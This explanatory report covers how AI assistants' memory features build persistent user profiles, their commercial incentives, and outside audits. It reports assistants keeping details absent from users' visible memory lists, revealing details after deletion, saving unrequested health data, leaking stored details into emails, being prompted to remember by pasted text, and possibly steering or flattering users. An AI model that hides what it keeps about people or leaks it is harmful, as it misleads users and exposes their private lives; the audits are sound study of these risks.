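# Commercial incentives behind AI assistants that remember and profile their users

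## What is a persistent user model?

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks requested in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Since 2024 all five companies have added features that carry information about a user from one conversation into later ones.

Suppose that in March a man planning a holiday tells ChatGPT that he photographs wildlife, cannot sleep without strong air conditioning and dislikes eating alone at a cramped table. In June he starts a new conversation and asks for help with a few free days in Singapore at the end of a work trip. He repeats none of what he said in March, yet the plan fits him. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 announcement of a new memory system, contains two answers to almost exactly this request. Without stored information, ChatGPT suggested a standard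 tour of Marina Bay, Chinatown and the food halls, with the beaches of Sentosa as an option. With it, ChatGPT suggested a bird park and a night safari, advised against Sentosa, ranked the food halls last because of the seating and treated air conditioning as the one firm requirement for the hotel. OpenAI chose the example to show its product in a good light, but it fairly illustrates the feature's purpose.

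### What the provider keeps

The language model behind an AI assistant retains nothing between conversations. It consists of billions of numerical parameters, which its developer sets during training and which chatting almost never changes. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a law firm's guide to AI memory, explains that even within one conversation, the application sends the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one (Loomba and Leong, 2026). To use information in later conversations, the product has to store it outside the model and supply it again.

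ChatGPT's first memory feature was simple. According to the instructions that ChatGPT received at the start of each conversation, which the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quoted, the model could write a note to a tool named "bio", and the text of the note would appear in later conversations. Newer systems also search old chats and keep rewriting a summary of them, but the model still reads text that the surrounding software has selected.

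A persistent user model is everything an assistant's provider keeps about a user across conversations and uses to adapt later answers, recommendations or ads. ("Model" here means a representation of a person, not the language model.) "Memory" is a narrower term that refers to the product feature that stores or retrieves information about a user across conversations. Its two main forms are saved memories, which are short written entries about the user in a list the user can usually inspect, and chat-history recall, which retrieves or summarizes past conversations without a separate entry for each fact.

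Memory is only part of a persistent user model, and this difference has practical consequences. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* states that switching memory off does not end certain limited uses of a user's context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. It also states that the summary available to users is a high-level view, which may omit details that ChatGPT can draw on in its answers.

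Keeping a persistent user model is different from training on user data. OpenAI may use personal chats and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off. That training changes a model that everybody uses, whereas a persistent user model is a record about one person that the provider can look up, correct or delete.

### Statements, inferences and connected apps

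Some of the record comes from what the user states, either as an instruction ("remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July") or in passing. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), OpenAI's post introducing the feature, a parent mentions that their toddler loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card with a jellyfish in a party hat. The parent didn't ask ChatGPT to remember this detail, but could recognize it in a list of entries because they had mentioned it.

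An inference is a conclusion the system draws that the user did not state. When OpenAI replaced its memory system in June 2026, Caswell (2026) noted in *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* that the new profile includes things the user never typed. Inferences can be useful, but also wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. A system that infers too readily might conclude that the user no longer has the allergy, and that mistake would then shape later recommendations without anyone noticing.

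The third source is connected apps, meaning other services, such as email or photos, whose contents the user lets the assistant read. Google launched a version of this for Gemini in January 2026 called Personal Intelligence, covering Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) describes standing in line at a tire shop without knowing his minivan's tire size. Gemini suggested tires suited to the family road trips it had found in his photos, read his license plate from a picture and identified the exact version of the van from his email. The example is concrete but promotional, since Woodward runs the Gemini app. Other companies have connected more sensitive records. Anthropic's *Release notes* for November 2026 announce a trial that lets paying US users link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to Claude.

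The sources overlap because a system can draw inferences from an inbox as easily as from a chat. Woodward concedes that hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that a user loves golf, when his real interest is his son, who plays. A companion paper on the technology, *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), gives the example of a receipt for heavy metal tickets that were a birthday present for a brother. Much of what people keep in their emails and photos concerns somebody else, and they didn't create it to describe themselves to an assistant. A profile based on this material can be far more detailed than one based on chats, but it also contains more errors for the user to find.

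### How it differs from a web advertising profile

Companies profiled their users long before chatbots. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of the stored memories of 80 ChatGPT users, describes the older method, in which a platform infers a person's interests and demographic group from behavioral data it collects, such as likes, shares and responses to ads. Advertisers and recommendation systems then use these inferences.

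An assistant's provider can instead draw on what people tell the assistant in private, in sentences and often with their reasons. One entry that Dash and colleagues reproduce records that a user has a fear of failure, particularly about major career decisions. A shop or a social network might guess at something like that from a run of purchases or late-night searches for job advertisements, but the assistant's provider has it because the user was talking about it.

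This contrast can be exaggerated, because people have typed candid questions into search engines for decades. Venkatachary presents Personal Intelligence as a continuation of how Google Search already used a person's history, for example to show someone looking for running shoes the brands they prefer. For Google, at least, the assistant's profile adds to the behavioral one, since Gemini can now combine past chats with search queries and YouTube history when it answers. Woodward counts it as an advantage that this data is already on Google's servers, so users need not send it elsewhere. Having the data also gives Google an advantage over rivals that do not run an email service or a video site.

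The other difference is what the profile's holder can do with it. A traditional platform mostly connects people who make content with people who view it. Its profile helps to decide which advertisement appears on a page, but somebody else wrote the advertisement. Dash and colleagues describe an assistant as an active party to the conversation, able to craft arguments, frame choices and offer what looks like support, all fitted to the user. When the user asks whether to take the job, the assistant can use what the profile records about their fear of failure. That makes good advice easier to give, and it would also make it easier to steer the user. How much such a system can steer people is an empirical question that this comparison does not settle.

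### From cookies to assistants that remember

Web profiling grew out of the cookie, a small file introduced in 1994 that lets a website recognize a returning browser. The main AI assistants gained memory thirty years later. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT with a small portion of users on February 13, 2024. The company's later history dates the launch to April, and VentureBeat reported the wider release to paying subscribers, which at first excluded Europe and South Korea. Free users received it in September.

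At this stage, saved memories were ChatGPT's only form of memory. OpenAI has since acknowledged that the system relied on strong cues to write them during a conversation, and that they went stale. On April 10, 2025, the company let ChatGPT draw on all of a paying user's past chats. Willison (2025) thought this made a huge difference to how ChatGPT works, because it could now act as if it recalled earlier conversations even when the user had not asked it to save anything. Free users got a lighter version that June.

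Other companies were adding memory to their assistants at the same time. At the end of 2024, Meta's assistant began to remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Microsoft gave Copilot a memory in April 2025, and its *Your AI Companion* refers to "building a richer user profile". Claude's memory came to business customers in September 2025 and to paying individuals from October, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025).

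Companies have also changed how they describe the feature. The essayist David Gaertner (2026) notes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that OpenAI first pitched it as a way to avoid repeating information, while a little over a year later Microsoft was promising that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner grants that marketing copy does not reveal how the systems work. It does show what the companies think people want from them.

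Until 2026, memory was mainly for subscribers. Anthropic opened it to free users on March 2, and by August Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* listed it as on by default for individual plans, free and paid. Google first offered Personal Intelligence to US subscribers and later made it free for US users of the Gemini app (Google, *Gemini Drops*), though people still have to choose to connect their apps. OpenAI's new memory system arrived on June 4 (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*), delayed partly because OpenAI had to cut the computing needed to serve free users to roughly a fifth before it could offer them the feature at scale. Tools for viewing what an assistant remembers sometimes came later. Google began to roll out a summary that lets users see, edit and delete what Gemini remembers only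 in November, and officially only for adults in the US with a Google AI plan (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*).

### What users want, what companies measure and who pays

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by things such as messages sent, time spent or days active. Retention is the share of users or subscribers who remain after a given period. A company can measure both from its own records, and both matter to it commercially. When Anthropic made memory free, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) described the company as trying to keep new consumers after a few days of exceptional demand, which is a retention motive.

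A user's reflective interests are harder to observe. They are what the user would endorse after informed thought, not what the user does in the moment or what an outsider thinks is good for people. They also vary between users. Claude leaves health and religious beliefs out of memory unless the user opts in, and Anthropic's reasoning is that one person may find a topic sensitive while another is tired of explaining it. Usage records are a poor guide to these interests, so a company would have to ask people, preferably some time after the conversation, or look at the choices they make outside it.

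Users often keep using an assistant for reasons they would endorse on reflection. For example, a woman with a gluten allergy lets Claude remember it. Claude then leaves wheat out of her weekly meal plans without a reminder, so she comes back every Sunday, and she would approve of the arrangement if asked.

Suppose she is up at midnight, worrying about a job offer, and the assistant ends each reply with another question based on the fears she has told it about. She stays until two. She sends more messages and spends more time, but in the morning she wishes she had gone to bed. In July 2026 Anthropic added optional break reminders and quiet hours to Claude, which let people decide in advance when to pause or stop. Someone who uses them may well send fewer messages but remain a subscriber for longer, so engagement can also fall while retention rises. Memory itself can lower engagement harmlessly,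 since a user who no longer has to explain the background may need two messages instead of five.

Which of these numbers a company cares about most depends a good deal on who pays it, and for what. There are four main arrangements, and one company can use several:

- **Subscription:** the user pays a fixed sum per period, such as the $20 a month that VentureBeat gave as the price of ChatGPT Plus in 2024.
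- **Advertising:** other businesses pay to put ads in front of users, which is the business of Facebook and Instagram, where the privacy group EPIC (2025) observed that AI systems increasingly drive Meta's advertising.
- **Sales commission:** a merchant pays the provider a share of the price when a user buys something through the assistant, which becomes possible once an assistant handles purchases, as Microsoft announced for Copilot in 2025.
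- **Payment by use:** the customer pays for the amount of work the model does, as software developers usually do when they build their own products on a company's model.

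## How do assistants build and use a model of a user?

In September, a woman asks an assistant for a training plan for a half-marathon on March 14. She says she injured her right knee in August and her physiotherapist has told her to avoid hills until November. The assistant can write the plan from that message alone. For these details to affect a conversation in October or the following June, the software around the language model has to pick out what to keep, store it, find it again and add it to the text the model reads. Companies describe parts of this process on their help pages but do not publish the full designs, as Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) note in *FORGETMENOT*, an audit of memory in five commercial assistants. However, researchers have published the general methods, and the companies disclose enough to show where their products differ.

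### From a message to a stored entry

An explicit request, such as "remember that I'm racing in March", makes it easy to choose what to save. Without one, a language model usually has to read the conversation and estimate which details will matter later. The race date and the ban on hills look more useful than a remark that it has rained all week.

Products differ widely in how much they keep. Jarin and colleagues invented two people and worked 83 kinds of personal detail into ordinary chats on free accounts, without ever asking the assistants to remember anything. After the chats were deleted, ChatGPT had kept 67 of the details and Claude 26. Keeping more is not always better, because the same remark can be worth storing for one person and not for another. *Personalize-then-Store* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of taste in hotels, which matters for months for Bob, who is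 planning his honeymoon over many conversations, but would only take up space for Alice, who occasionally asks about travel.

The software can also treat words in a pasted document as a request from the user. When Jarin and colleagues pasted text with phrases like "remember this" and asked for help with it, the share of details that Copilot kept rose from 40% to 65%. If the woman pastes an email from her physiotherapist that ends "remember to rest the knee" and asks only for a summary, the software may keep an entry about her knee after the conversation ends.

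A knee injury is health information, which Claude leaves out of memory unless the user opts in. Claude shows a notice offering this option the first time it leaves something out for this reason, but opting in does not make it save earlier remarks, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalize its answers. The drawback of Anthropic's caution is that if Claude remembers the race but not the knee injury, it may suggest hill sprints in October unless she brings up the injury again.

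In a product that keeps both, the entry might read:

> Training for a half-marathon on March 14. Injured right knee in August. Physiotherapist advises no hills until November.

Before adding a new entry about a user, the software should check the existing record. If an older entry says she has given up running, a new one saying she runs has to replace it, or the two will contradict each other. ChatGPT's original saved memories had this fault, and the technology site Thurrott reported that OpenAI's example of a contradiction involved a user training for a marathon.

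Entries also need to change as time passes. ChatGPT's newer system runs a background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", that reviews past conversations and revises what it has stored. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. From the date alone, the software can work out after March 14 that the race is over, but not whether the woman ran it.

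The finished entry is stored in her account, separately from the chat it came from. In ChatGPT and Claude, deleting the September chat can therefore leave the entry in place, in which case she has to delete it separately.

### Finding the entry again

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and irrelevant material can make its responses worse. The software may add a short summary of the user to every conversation, but it has to search a longer record for the parts relevant to the new message.

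Searching for matching words would miss too much. A question about "joint pain" should find a note about a "sore knee". Many systems therefore use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. A separate model produces the lists, and its training gives passages with similar meanings similar numbers. The software makes an embedding for each stored passage, makes another for the new message, and looks for the closest matches. A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists *a* and *b* is:

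(*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + …) ÷ (length of *a* × length of *b*)

A result near 1 means that the two texts are close in meaning, and a result near 0 means that they have little to do with each other. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. In October the woman asks where she could go running on a weekend in Lisbon. Her question is represented by (0.8, 0.6), her training entry by (0.6, 0.8) and an entry about the software she uses at work by (−0.6, 0.8). Each list has length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of matching numbers. The training entry scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 and the work entry scores −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, so the assistant's software retrieves the training entry.

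It then adds the entry to the text that the model reads along with her question. This combination of search and added text is called retrieval-augmented generation. Anthropic uses it when Claude searches past chats, and each search appears as a step in the conversation, with links to the chats Claude found. OpenAI says ChatGPT searches a user's history when context is likely to help, rather than before every answer. ChatGPT can also use what it finds to word a web search, for instance by adding a user's diet to a search for restaurants.

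With the entry in its context, the model can recommend the flat riverside path in Lisbon and advise her against the steep streets of the old town. She gets a better answer without having to explain her knee problem again.

### How the same entry spoils a later answer

Similarity of meaning is a poor test of whether a fact still holds. A question about mountain walks in June will closely match a note about avoiding hills, even though the physiotherapist's advice applied only until November. Unless the software has updated the note or the model takes the date into account, the outdated advice will affect the answer.

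An inference can make this worse. Over the winter the woman twice asks for indoor exercises, and a background process combines those requests with the September entry into a new one: "Prefers low-impact exercise and avoids hills." She avoided hills for about two months because her physiotherapist told her to, and trained indoors because of the weather, but she never expressed such a preference. The new entry has no end date, so when she asks in June for a week of walking in the Alps, the assistant suggests lakeside paths and cable cars.

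OpenAI's own example of a stale memory is easier to spot. A user back home in California asked for takeout that was still open that night, and ChatGPT listed places in Singapore, where it was 5:19 on Sunday morning. The woman planning her walking holiday may well not notice the stale memory in her case, because the lakeside paths are good suggestions and she never sees the routes that the assistant left out.

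An assistant can also bring up a correct, current fact in the wrong place. A user who asks for help with a job application probably doesn't want the letter to praise her recovery from a knee injury. Syracuse University's advice on Claude gives the milder example of someone who once spent an hour arranging catering for a meeting and doesn't need to hear about sandwich platters in every new chat.

### Lists, searches, summaries and connected apps

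The kind of memory affects how likely these errors are and how easily a user can find them. Saved memories are the easiest to check because the user can read the list and delete what is wrong. Some versions of ChatGPT also let users search and sort the list or look at earlier versions. But an outdated entry can remain for years if the user doesn't review the list.

Chat-history recall covers far more, including details nobody thought worth saving at the time. OpenAI sets no separate storage limit on what ChatGPT can draw on this way. Users have no list to check in advance and usually find out what the assistant looked up only after it has answered. ChatGPT can show sources below a response, such as an old chat or a file, though OpenAI cautions that these may not include everything that shaped the response. The typical mistake is to retrieve an old conversation that resembles the new one but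 has no bearing on it.

A periodic summary condenses many conversations into a description of the person. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes ChatGPT's current version as a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel. A summary can connect facts that a list would keep apart, such as the injury, the race and the indoor training. For the same reason, it can mix the user's statements with guesses, so a reader cannot tell which is which. Users can type a correction into ChatGPT's summary or choose "Don't mention this again", but that option only makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up the subject and leaves the original source in place.

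OpenAI and Anthropic have moved in opposite directions on how to store memories. OpenAI began with a list of entries and now prefers a summary that it keeps rewriting. Claude's earlier memory was a summary refreshed every 24 hours, which only a small number of organizations still use. The current version writes separate topics during the conversation, so if a user mentions a new deadline in one chat, the next chat already has it. Users can also edit a topic, and the change applies to every later conversation. For the woman with the knee injury, a topic about running would be easier to correct than a sentence in a general summary of her.

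Connected apps supply information that the user never gave the assistant. If the woman links her Gmail account to Gemini, the confirmation of a physiotherapy appointment could reveal the injury before she mentions it. Setting up a connection can also add to the stored data. According to Google, before Gemini can personalize answers from Google Photos, users must let Google group the faces in their pictures, mark which face is theirs, and let Google estimate where pictures without a location were taken. To remove a fact, the user has to delete the chats that mention it and disconnect the app that contains it, because Gemini could otherwise pick it up again from either one. If the woman only deletes the email, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

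### Six assistants at the end of 2026

Memory was on by default in all five assistants that Jarin and colleagues tested in June and July 2026: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Replika, a companion app made by Luka. The entries for Copilot, Replika and Meta AI show what the researchers found on free accounts that summer.

| Assistant | Default | What it draws on | What users can do | Free and paid plans | Main source |
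|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On | Past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files, connected apps | Edit a summary or list, see some sources, use temporary chats | Memory on both, with more capacity on Plus and Pro | OpenAI |
| Gemini | On for past chats, off for connected apps | Past chats, standing instructions, Gmail, Photos, Search, YouTube and other apps | Delete chats, disconnect apps, switch personalization off for one chat | Past-chat memory on both, with an editable summary officially for US subscribers | Google |
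| Claude | On for individual plans, off for sensitive topics | Chats, tasks that Claude carries out online, direct requests to remember | Edit topics, pause or reset memory, switch it off for one chat, use incognito chats | Memory on both, but search of past chats only on paid plans | Anthropic |
| Copilot | On | Chats | View and delete memories, though the visible list stayed empty after ordinary chats | Free accounts include memory | Jarin and colleagues |
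| Meta AI | No long-term memory by mid-2026 | The current conversation | Not applicable | Not applicable | Jarin and colleagues |
| Replika | On | Chats | View and delete memories | Free accounts include memory | Jarin and colleagues |

Jarin and colleagues report that Meta AI still supported long-term memory in early 2026 but dropped it during their study, so they left the assistant out. Meta had promoted the feature only a year earlier. The finding comes from outside testing rather than an announcement by Meta, and it covers only the memory feature, not other data Meta may keep about its users.

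Assistants now remember things for free users too, but paying users get more memory and better tools. 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini's past-chat memory, originally for subscribers, began reaching free users everywhere except Europe in February 2026. Google also planned to extend free use of connected apps beyond the US, according to Engadget's *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users*. The official limits do not always match what people can use. Keverenge reported that Gemini's editable summary worked in a browser on a free account outside the US, but not in the mobile app.

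Default settings matter more than the number of settings, since many people never open them. Google wrote that it turned past-chat memory on by default in Canada to make Gemini's answers more relevant, which is a fair reason. But Gemini can personalize answers from connected apps only while a setting called Keep Activity is on, and that setting also lets Google use the person's chats to train its AI models. Someone who wants Gemini to read her race registration in Gmail therefore has to let Google train on her chats, though the feature doesn't obviously require it. ChatGPT lets users keep memory on and turn training off.

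### How much memory improves answers

Memory helps most clearly with questions that depend on many personal details. In one of OpenAI's demonstrations, an underwater photographer asked what to buy so that the camera could control the flash automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a general shopping list and left the user to check which parts worked together. With memory, it named a trigger for the user's exact camera housing and warned that probably no single device would work with both of the user's flash models. To get the better answer without memory, the photographer would have had to list all the equipment again.

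OpenAI has also measured how reliably ChatGPT does this. On questions that depend on a fact from an earlier chat, the 2024 system used the fact correctly 41.5% of the time, the 2025 system 67.9% and the 2026 system 82.8%, according to The Decoder. The score for following a user's preferences rose from 31.4% in 2024 to 71.3% in 2026. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* adds that accuracy on questions affected by the passage of time rose from 52.2% to 75.1% in the last year. ChatGPT therefore still fails on about a quarter of these questions, the kind on which the woman's walking holiday depends.

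These scores are weaker evidence of how much better an assistant becomes overall. OpenAI compared each memory system with the previous one, on the versions for paying subscribers, and chose questions that need stored information. Most people also ask many questions that don't. If one question in ten depends on memory, the rise in factual recall from 67.9% to 82.8% improves about 1.5 answers in every hundred. None of the three measures counts cases where the assistant uses a remembered fact that makes the answer worse. Memory can also lead an assistant to flatter people more as it learns about them, which these measures wouldn't detect.

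Outside researchers have looked more closely at the first step, choosing what to keep. A test by In and colleagues uses 20 simulated users, each with well over a year of conversations and an average of 53 facts worth storing. Every fact comes with a question that the assistant can answer only if it has kept that fact. The researchers also set how long the assistant should keep each fact. It should keep a stable preference until the preference changes, and a project detail until the project ends. By that standard, it should keep the woman's training schedule until the race and then replace it.

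They then tried skipping storage for conversations that the user would never need again. When the software was told exactly which conversations those were, it kept considerably more of the useful facts in the same amount of space, and later answers improved. When it had to work this out for itself, the gains were small. Language models generated the users and their conversations, and the person who checked their realism was one of the authors, so the size of the effect could be quite different for real people.

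Neither set of tests followed real users to find out whether memory saved them time or led to better decisions. The strongest evidence would come from answering people's own questions with and without memory, then asking them some time later which answers had served them better. Gemini's "Try without personalization" button already supports the first half of this comparison by regenerating an answer without the user's stored information.

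## What do stored profiles contain, and can users control them?

OpenAI and its competitors do not publish what their assistants remember about people. To find out, outside researchers have had to persuade real users to share their data or create fictional users and check what the assistants stored about them.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. Dash and colleagues recruited 80 regular ChatGPT users who requested their data from OpenAI and donated it to research. About a third were in the US and most of the others were in Europe, and all had held at least 100 conversations. ChatGPT had saved 2,050 memories about 65 of them, roughly 32 per person.

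Users had asked for very few of these entries. The researchers searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", found such phrases in 84 cases, and concluded that ChatGPT had initiated the other 96%. A keyword search misses requests worded differently, such as "from now on, call me Sam", so the real share may be a little lower. This doesn't show that people objected to the unrequested entries, since many would rather not repeat themselves, and OpenAI had stated in its documentation that ChatGPT might save useful details unprompted.

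The researchers had a language model, GPT-4o, classify the entries using definitions from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It labeled 28% of entries as containing personal data and 7% as containing special-category data, which European law protects most strictly and which includes health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Both figures are rough, because when two of the researchers labeled 100 entries by hand, the model's labels matched theirs only 74% of the time on average. The 28% also looks low legally, since the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover nearly everything in a named user's account. ChatGPT had stored special-category data about 54% of participants, and health information about 35%.

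OpenAI's help page *Your Year with ChatGPT* says the company trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information, such as health details, unless a user explicitly asks. The donated data don't fit this policy well. About 144 entries (7%) contained sensitive information, and even if all 84 of the requests that the researchers detected had concerned such information, some 60 of these entries would remain that no user had asked for. Garimella notes in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* that OpenAI's FAQ now also warns users that sensitive information may appear in memory if they share it, a warning that fits the donated data better than the policy does.

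The study's most quoted figure is that 52% of entries contain psychological information. GPT-4o was used to label entries for seven kinds of mental state, and its labels matched those of human labelers 93% of the time. The categories are broad enough to include both an entry that a user "has been feeling lonely at times, despite having friends and family" and one that a user has learned what a Gantt chart is. Nearly three-quarters of the psychological entries record a desire, which can be any preference or goal. Emotions appear in 14% of them, or about 7% of all entries. Most of this material therefore concerns what people want and plan to do, which an assistant also needs to know to be useful over several months.

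Dash and colleagues also checked whether the entries were true to the conversations. They report that 84% are directly grounded in what users said, but this figure is the average share of words in an entry that appeared anywhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The overlap with the message that triggered the entry was 47%. An entry can reuse a person's words and still get the facts wrong, so a better guide is a second test, in which GPT-4o judged whether each entry followed from the user's history. It rated 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as having weak or no support, which works out to about three doubtful entries for the average user. Some of these may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. Others were guesses, such as when one user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana.

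### Health information in chats and memories

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 179,057 conversations from a larger group of 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They argue that many people in these countries treat a free assistant as an informal doctor because clinics are crowded or expensive. Using a language model, they found health information in 21% of the conversations.

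That count is generous because its largest category was age, gender or occupation given as background to a health question, followed by diet, exercise and sleep. The researchers also told the model to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom or a drug was describing their own health unless they said otherwise. The model rated 3.6% of conversations, or more than 6,500, as high or extreme risk, typically because they named a clinic or doctor, included a patient number, or revealed a stigmatized condition such as addiction or HIV.

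Zaman and Hoque conclude that ChatGPT's memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnoses, but their data only weakly support this. The model labeled 41% of the 7,051 memory entries as health information, about double the share for conversations, but most of those entries recorded only age, gender or occupation. It rated 82% of all entries as carrying no privacy risk and 3.6% as high-risk, the same high-risk share as in conversations. Symptoms were the main subject of about 1.8% of memory entries, compared with 3.4% of conversations.

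Individual entries can still be alarming. One recorded that the user was receiving outpatient treatment for opioid addiction (the researchers altered identifying details before publication).

Zaman and Hoque's results support the finding about who starts an entry. They searched for requests in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and found a request behind fewer than 5% of entries. Like Dash and colleagues, however, they studied ChatGPT's older saved memories. They report that since OpenAI moved to a summary, the data users can download no longer seems to include memory entries. That makes it much harder for researchers to study the new system the same way.

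### Testing the promise of control

Since it launched memory with the words "You're in control," OpenAI has answered such concerns by pointing out that users can view their memories, delete them and switch memory off. Its competitors offer similar controls. A record that people can inspect and erase is much less worrying than one they cannot, but only if the visible record is complete and deletion removes what it is supposed to remove. Jarin and colleagues tested both conditions in their audit of about 3,800 sessions.

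The researchers had their two invented people chat with the assistants about their lives, then deleted the chats but left memory in place. They compared the details in each assistant's visible memory with those it could still supply when asked. In a separate test, they also deleted the memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. The table shows the results for ordinary chats.

| Assistant | Details kept, out of 83 | Visible in the user's memory list | Given in answer to "What do you remember about me?" | Direct questions that still revealed the detail after deletion |
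|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 67 | 33 | 26 | 26.7% |
| Gemini | 28 | 0 | 14 | 0.0% |
| Copilot | 33 | 0 | 15 | 23.8% |
| Claude | 26 | 21 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Replika | 49 | 32 | 35 | 13.4% |

The assistants had kept 203 details in total, but users could see only 86. ChatGPT, for example, revealed one invented user's drug use, which did not appear in its visible memory. The researchers describe the gap between kept and visible details as around 20%, but that is a share of all 83 details in the test, not of the details the assistants had kept. Claude's list was the most complete, but Claude gave only five details when the researchers asked what it remembered, so a user would have learned much less by asking than by opening the list. Google added an editable summary to Gemini after the audit, which may have narrowed Gemini's gap.

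The deletion results are more troubling for OpenAI, but also less certain. After the researchers had deleted everything, ChatGPT still revealed details such as one person's ulcerative colitis and approved work visa. The researchers had chosen unusual details to make lucky guesses unlikely. They waited only 48 hours, though, and OpenAI allows up to 30 days to erase deleted chats from its systems. But according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately, so the 30-day period doesn't explain why ChatGPT could still use the remaining copy in an answer.

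Copilot's results are harder to interpret. It revealed details in reply to 24% of direct questions after ordinary chats but only 2% after chats with pasted text, even though it had kept more from the pasted text. Swings like this, in a test with only two invented people, are a reason not to rely on the exact rates. The rates for Gemini and Claude, which stayed below 8% even with pasted text, still suggest that an assistant can have memory and forget nearly everything on request.

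The audit tested deletion but not the off switch. OpenAI's help pages show that several controls, including that switch, do less than their names suggest. Turning saved memory off does not delete what ChatGPT has already remembered, according to OpenAI's *How does Reference saved memories work?*. The newer command "Delete and turn off memory" erases the information in the summary but leaves past chats in place, according to the company's *Memory FAQ*. If the woman with the knee injury wants ChatGPT to forget it, she has to clear the memory, then find and delete every chat that mentions her knee.

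Users also have to know that a memory exists. OpenAI states that ChatGPT tells users when it saves something, but when Zaman and Hoque tried this, the notice did not always appear. Some products have better controls than others, but users cannot correct an entry they cannot see. Jarin and colleagues want regulators to apply existing rights of access and deletion to everything that can influence an assistant's answers, including information missing from the list users can see.

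### How a stored detail can do harm

A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to inform a specialist, but not her employer. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built a theory of privacy, called contextual integrity, on such expectations. Under this theory, privacy is violated when information leaves the setting in which someone shared it, against the norms of that setting. AI memory is designed to move information between settings, so it can hurt users even when no hacker or advertiser is involved. For example, a woman who asked ChatGPT about a miscarriage in March may not want it to allude to the subject in June, while she is sharing her screen with colleagues.

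People can partly protect themselves by leaving out personal details, but a system can still infer a good deal from what remains. Yang and Iqbal (2026), in *PROMPTPET*, tested a profiler on chatbot queries from which they had removed identifying details. It still recovered an average of 1.93 labels per query from a standard list of audience categories that advertisers use. Many such interests are harmless, and the test does not show what assistant providers infer. But some requests are sensitive in themselves. If someone with depression asks for a therapist nearby, the request still reveals that they are looking for a therapist after the town and the diagnosis are removed.

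Rewording a prompt can help users reveal less about themselves when the answer does not depend on who is asking. Dash and colleagues built a tool that turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The advice may be just as good, and the assistant has less reason to record a drug habit. But next month the assistant will have no record that the user has been trying to quit.

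Another risk is re-identification, which means working out whom a record describes even without a name. A profile makes this easier by collecting details that were scattered over months of chats. Zaman and Hoque describe an entry, again with altered details, about a 52-year-old who runs a family farm and attends a local rehabilitation program for severe depression. A neighbor in a rural district might well recognize the person from that entry.

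Stored details can also reach other people directly when an assistant can act for its user. Jarin and colleagues tested this with Gemini, the only one of the five assistants that would send an email by itself. They used requests they expected to draw out stored information, and counted a leak when the recipient received a detail that nobody had mentioned in the current conversation. The leakage rate was 31.9%, and 59 of the 83 details leaked at least once. The leaked details included a home address, emergency treatment after a miscarriage, and a family's decision to disinherit someone who had come out as gay.

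The researchers were trying to cause leaks, so this rate does not measure how often Gemini leaks information in everyday emails. The safeguards were also uneven. Identifiers leaked at a rate of only about 10%, while several other categories leaked almost completely. A leaked medical history is harder to remedy than a stolen passport number, which can do a lot of damage but can be replaced.

People may also read users' conversations as part of the company's operations. Two ChatGPT users allege in a proposed class action that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. This is only an allegation so far. Even a complete and accurate memory list, however, would not show users who had read their chats.

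### When a court wants the chats

Deleting a chat does not erase it if a court has ordered the company to keep it. In late 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, because deleted chats might contain evidence of copying. The order also covered temporary chats, as Willison noted in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. It applied to free and most paid accounts but not to the enterprise and education versions.

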